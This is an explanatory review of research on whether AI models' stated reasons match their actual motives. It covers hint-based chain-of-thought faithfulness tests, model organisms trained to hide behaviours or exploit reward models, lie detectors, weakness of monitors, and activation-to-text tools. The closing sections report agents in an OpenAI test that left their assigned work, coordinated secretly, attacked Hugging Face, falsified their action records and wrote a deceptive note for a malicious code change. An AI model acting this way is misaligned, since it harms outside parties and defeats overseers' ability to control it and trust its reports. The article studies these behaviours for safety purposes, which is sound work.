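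Since a written chain of thought may not reflect what decided an answer, the researchers also looked for the belief in tasks that the organisms' training had not covered, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms used the trained gender in 60% of these cases for one base model and 78% for another. This provides evidence of a belief without asking the model whether it has one.

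The right response depends on why the agent doesn't state its motive. If it was trained not to, a lie detector might catch it, but present detectors are weak. Cooney and colleagues tested three that use a model's activations or its probabilities for certain answers. Their typical accuracy was 81 to 85% on models that a prompt had told to lie, but only 50 to 65% on the trained organisms, where 50% is chance. If the agent has the information but does not report it, an adapter may be enough. If the agent doesn't know its motive, honesty will not help, and the manager has to study its behaviour.

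The reward-exploiting organism's failure to report an underlying aim is hard to classify. Its honest persona sometimes mentioned the reward model when explaining a response, so the network has at least some information about the aim. Shenoy and colleagues had trained their adapter to name a single behaviour for each model, which may explain why it listed habits but missed what they had in common. Or the organism may have no unified aim to report, only separate habits that its creators describe as one.

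### From installed motives to ordinary ones

Developers would most like to know about unintended motives, which may form gradually over the whole of training. The motives that researchers train in for these tests are probably easier for a model to report, because they are usually added in a short period of fine-tuning at the end, and each is strong, narrow and easy to put into a sentence. Cooney and colleagues created theirs by giving a model a written description of the behaviour, recording how it acted, and training it to act that way without the description. They warn that the result may still resemble a model following instructions, and that lies which arise at other stages of training may look quite different inside the network.

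In one experiment, introspection adapters were much worse at reporting behaviours that were not new. An adapter normally learns from copies of an original model and then describes what later training has added. Shenoy and colleagues took two organisms with hidden behaviours and treated each as the original model, so the behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training. Correct reports fell from 22% and 26% of answers to 8% and 10%. The organisms scored 0% without an adapter, so it still helped, but these behaviours had also been deliberately installed. For the real original model, the adapter gives so many false reports that the true ones are hard to pick out, and there is no list of known behaviours to check them against.

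The best evidence that the results carry over is that GPT-4o got better at reporting weights it already had. But those weights concerned the tastes of fictional characters such as Jean Valjean, and the same general knowledge about a character could produce both the choice and the report. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with several attributes.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides contrary evidence from ordinary dispositions, such as a model's tendency to agree with any statement. After training in self-prediction, the score for how well a Llama model's self-reports matched its behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and a Qwen model's rose from 0.13 to 0.20. The models that Contreras tested were no better at describing their everyday habits.

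The experiments show that a network can hold usable information about a tendency that was never named in its training examples, and that further training can make the tendency easier to report. They do not provide an error rate for the question a manager would ask. To get one, researchers would need motives that arose in ordinary training and that they could confirm without asking the model. They could start with something small, like the purchasing agent's possible preference for the first supplier in the list. If they gave the agent the same offers arranged in a thousand different orders, they would know, before asking the agent, whether it had the preference.

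## Stated reasons compared with actual causes, in experiments and in real incidents

Researchers can shuffle the purchasing agent's list of suppliers to test whether the order affects its choice, then check whether the agent's stated reasons mention the order. Similar experiments plant a cause in the prompt, so researchers know what changed the answer without first having to train a motive into the agent. In real incidents, nobody has planted the causes, so investigators have to infer them from records.

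### Planting a cause in the prompt

The usual design has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a particular wrong answer. It might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as the cause.
4. They check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

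The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a chain of thought is faithful if it identifies all the important causes of an answer and correctly describes how they led to it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked.

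In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier experiment.

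The higher score doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had become more open about using hints. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgements. To test how much the judging method affected the score, he assessed the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program counted any key phrase such as "professor believes" as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

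| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
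| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is among the hints that models acknowledge least according to one method, but it is the hint they acknowledge most according to the other. The models evidently often mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as the reason for their answer. A reader would learn that the model had seen the hint, but not that the hint had determined the answer.

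Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. One possible reason is that any change of wording can make a model switch answers. Young compared prompts with a hint only to prompts without one, so some of the switches may have been unrelated to what the hint suggested. In those cases, the model had no influence from the hint to report.

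Young also moved the wrong answer to the top of the list to test something close to the purchasing agent's suspected bias. This changed only 186 answers, about 3% of trials.

A manager who sees only an agent's final message will miss most of its admissions about what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' thinking text with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

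### Preferences that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from e-mails, notes and web pages rather than from the request itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference*, tested whether this affects what 15 openly available models disclose. In one scenario, the model was asked about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also received material that revealed the user's politics. This material was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw text, such as e-mails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same material either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

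They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the material came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Moving the material from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate by 8 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model.

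These rates cover only answers that followed the preference. The share of all answers that a model tailors without recording it is

share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

For example, if an agent follows a preference in 50% of its answers and records the decision in 40% of those, it tailors 30% of all its answers (0.5 × 0.6) without recording it. In every model tested, this share was higher for tool results, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

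So if the purchasing agent finds an e-mail in which its manager praises supplier B, it may be less likely to write that it is choosing B to please the manager than if the praise had been in the request. Instructing models to say where each piece of information came from did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models tailored more answers to the user's message without recording that they had done so.

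Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rate the tailored one higher about 71 to 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Access to the reasoning had raised this figure by only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two or three points from the reasoning in every condition. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is less informative to monitors.

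### How a model added 36 and 59

A hint experiment can show that an explanation omits a cause, but not how the model reached its answer. To find that out, researchers have to trace the computation inside the network. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

The model used two routes at once. One produced a rough estimate, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since 6 + 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

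When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method that children learn at school:

6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

Both methods give the right answer, so checking the sum would not reveal that the explanation is wrong. The model probably learned the explanation from text in which people describe how to add. It separately learned how to add, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation. Anyone who had been to school could have given the same explanation without examining the model, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard it is not evidence of introspection.

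One sum doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. The tracing also has a weakness, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers read the features from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, and the two may work differently. They can reduce this problem by changing features and observing the original model's answer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

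### Reasoning that does the work

Claude explained the sum after computing it, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. If Claude had written out the same carrying steps first, it could have read them back and used them in the calculation.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. The answer often stayed the same, though this varied by task. When it did, it had not depended on the part they changed.

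A model's written steps do not always show how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the error. Following its written steps would give a different answer. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Tracing showed that the model worked backwards from the hint and wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 because it needed that value to arrive at 4.

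Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it. To compare forty offers with different discounts and delivery charges, for example, the purchasing agent would probably have to write down totals and read them back. If changing one of those totals changes the order, the manager can treat the text as a record of the calculation, though it may still leave out why the agent compared prices at all. The agent can pick the first supplier in a list without writing any steps, so the reasons it gives for that choice are only a hypothesis.

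A model's later account of its reasoning may be less accurate than its thinking text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers edited models' thinking text to include invented reasons for leaving out an expected item. One reason for avoiding Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The paper reports that the inserted text shaped the models' outputs, but the models would not say so.

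Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Young discusses an argument by Baker and colleagues that the written reasoning only has to be connected to dangerous behaviour, and does not have to describe the computation completely. Many researchers make the stronger assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that the central claims of 21.7% depended on this assumption.

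### Putting an activation into words

Since a model's explanation can differ from its computation, researchers have tried translating the activations into English directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this in 2026, called a natural language autoencoder. It works like this:

1. Researchers take an activation h from one layer of a model.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns h into a short English description.
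3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

The score compares this distance with the distance from h to the average activation, h̄:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

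Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. In their example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as being the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, a description could identify an activation in the purchasing agent by its connection with delivery dates and wrongly add that the activation determined the agent's order.

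One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments supports this criticism. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims, which suggests that a false claim can help reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training. The removal experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

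Other methods have still confirmed some of the tool's findings. In one case, a model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that the model was reusing a stored answer, and tracing supported this. An automated auditor with access to such descriptions also found the cause of the reward-exploiting organism's behaviour without seeing its training data.

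In both cases, researchers could check the descriptions against either a trace or a motive they had installed. Šekrst and Geld point out that nobody has such a reference for a hidden motive in an ordinary model. They recommend testing a description's predictions. If an activation in the purchasing agent represents a preference for fast delivery, weakening it should make the agent more willing to accept slow suppliers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also advise using the descriptions as hypotheses, so the criticism applies mainly to people who treat them as a direct record of a model's thoughts.

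### Inferring motives from the records of an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of its agents' hacking skills in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour together.

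METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that show individual agents' actions and original chains of thought. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them compare an agent's reasoning with what it told others and what it did.

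METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had decided that their tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. They already had an unintended way to produce the required answers, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so stealing more answers would not have helped.

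The agents' behaviour was consistent with this motive. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have stopped for another reason.

The agents' reasoning showed that they believed the scorer made such a check, but it didn't. Without that reasoning, someone who knew how the scorer worked and what the agents did would struggle to explain why they carried on after they had the answers.

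There is also some evidence that the reasoning was candid. The agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also put a lot of effort into finding ways to falsify the records of their actions, but METR saw no interest in falsifying their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it mentions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so the agents may not have learned to worry about who reads them. Candid reasoning can still be incomplete, and an agent may have responded to influences that it never wrote down.

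METR is less sure of its account than it would be for a simpler incident. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of actions. All the cases METR found were small tests, but larger falsifications could be harder to detect.

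### Agents' accounts compared with their logs

METR could not question most of the agents afterwards, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model that about 95% of them ran on. The closest thing to a later explanation is a note that one agent attached to a change it proposed to Hugging Face's private code. The note was inaccurate and made the change look harmless, but the transcript showed that the change was malicious. METR describes the agent's behaviour as deceptive, which would make the note a lie rather than a confabulation.

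The agents that METR used for its analysis then misdescribed the episode. The first agent's summary did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that either agent had intentionally played the behaviour down. A company that asks one agent to explain what another did should therefore check the explanation against the original log.

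Another agent made what appears to be an honest mistake about its own influence. It had started the main message board, and when others joined, it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. According to the records, agents joined this board after finding messages already on it. The agent was partly right, since others had independently set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. It could not have found its mistake by introspection, because the evidence was in other agents' transcripts.

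### Real stakes without a control

In these records, agents pursue a goal for days and write down their reasoning without being asked to justify themselves. The incident began as a test, but the agents attacked a real company. In a typical hint experiment, by contrast, a model answers one question with nothing at stake and may detect that it is in an experiment. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in 14.1% of one model's transcripts in one condition.

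The records don't include a run that differed only in the suspected cause. METR also had no independent record of the agents' motives to compare with their reasoning. Most of its transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they provide little evidence about the reasoning of agents that never found it.

A company could test METR's conclusion in a sealed simulation by restarting copies of an agent from just before it joined the attack and telling half of them that the scorer does not read transcripts. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, far fewer of the copies told this should join than of the others. OpenAI could not run this experiment on most of the agents involved without reactivating the research model.
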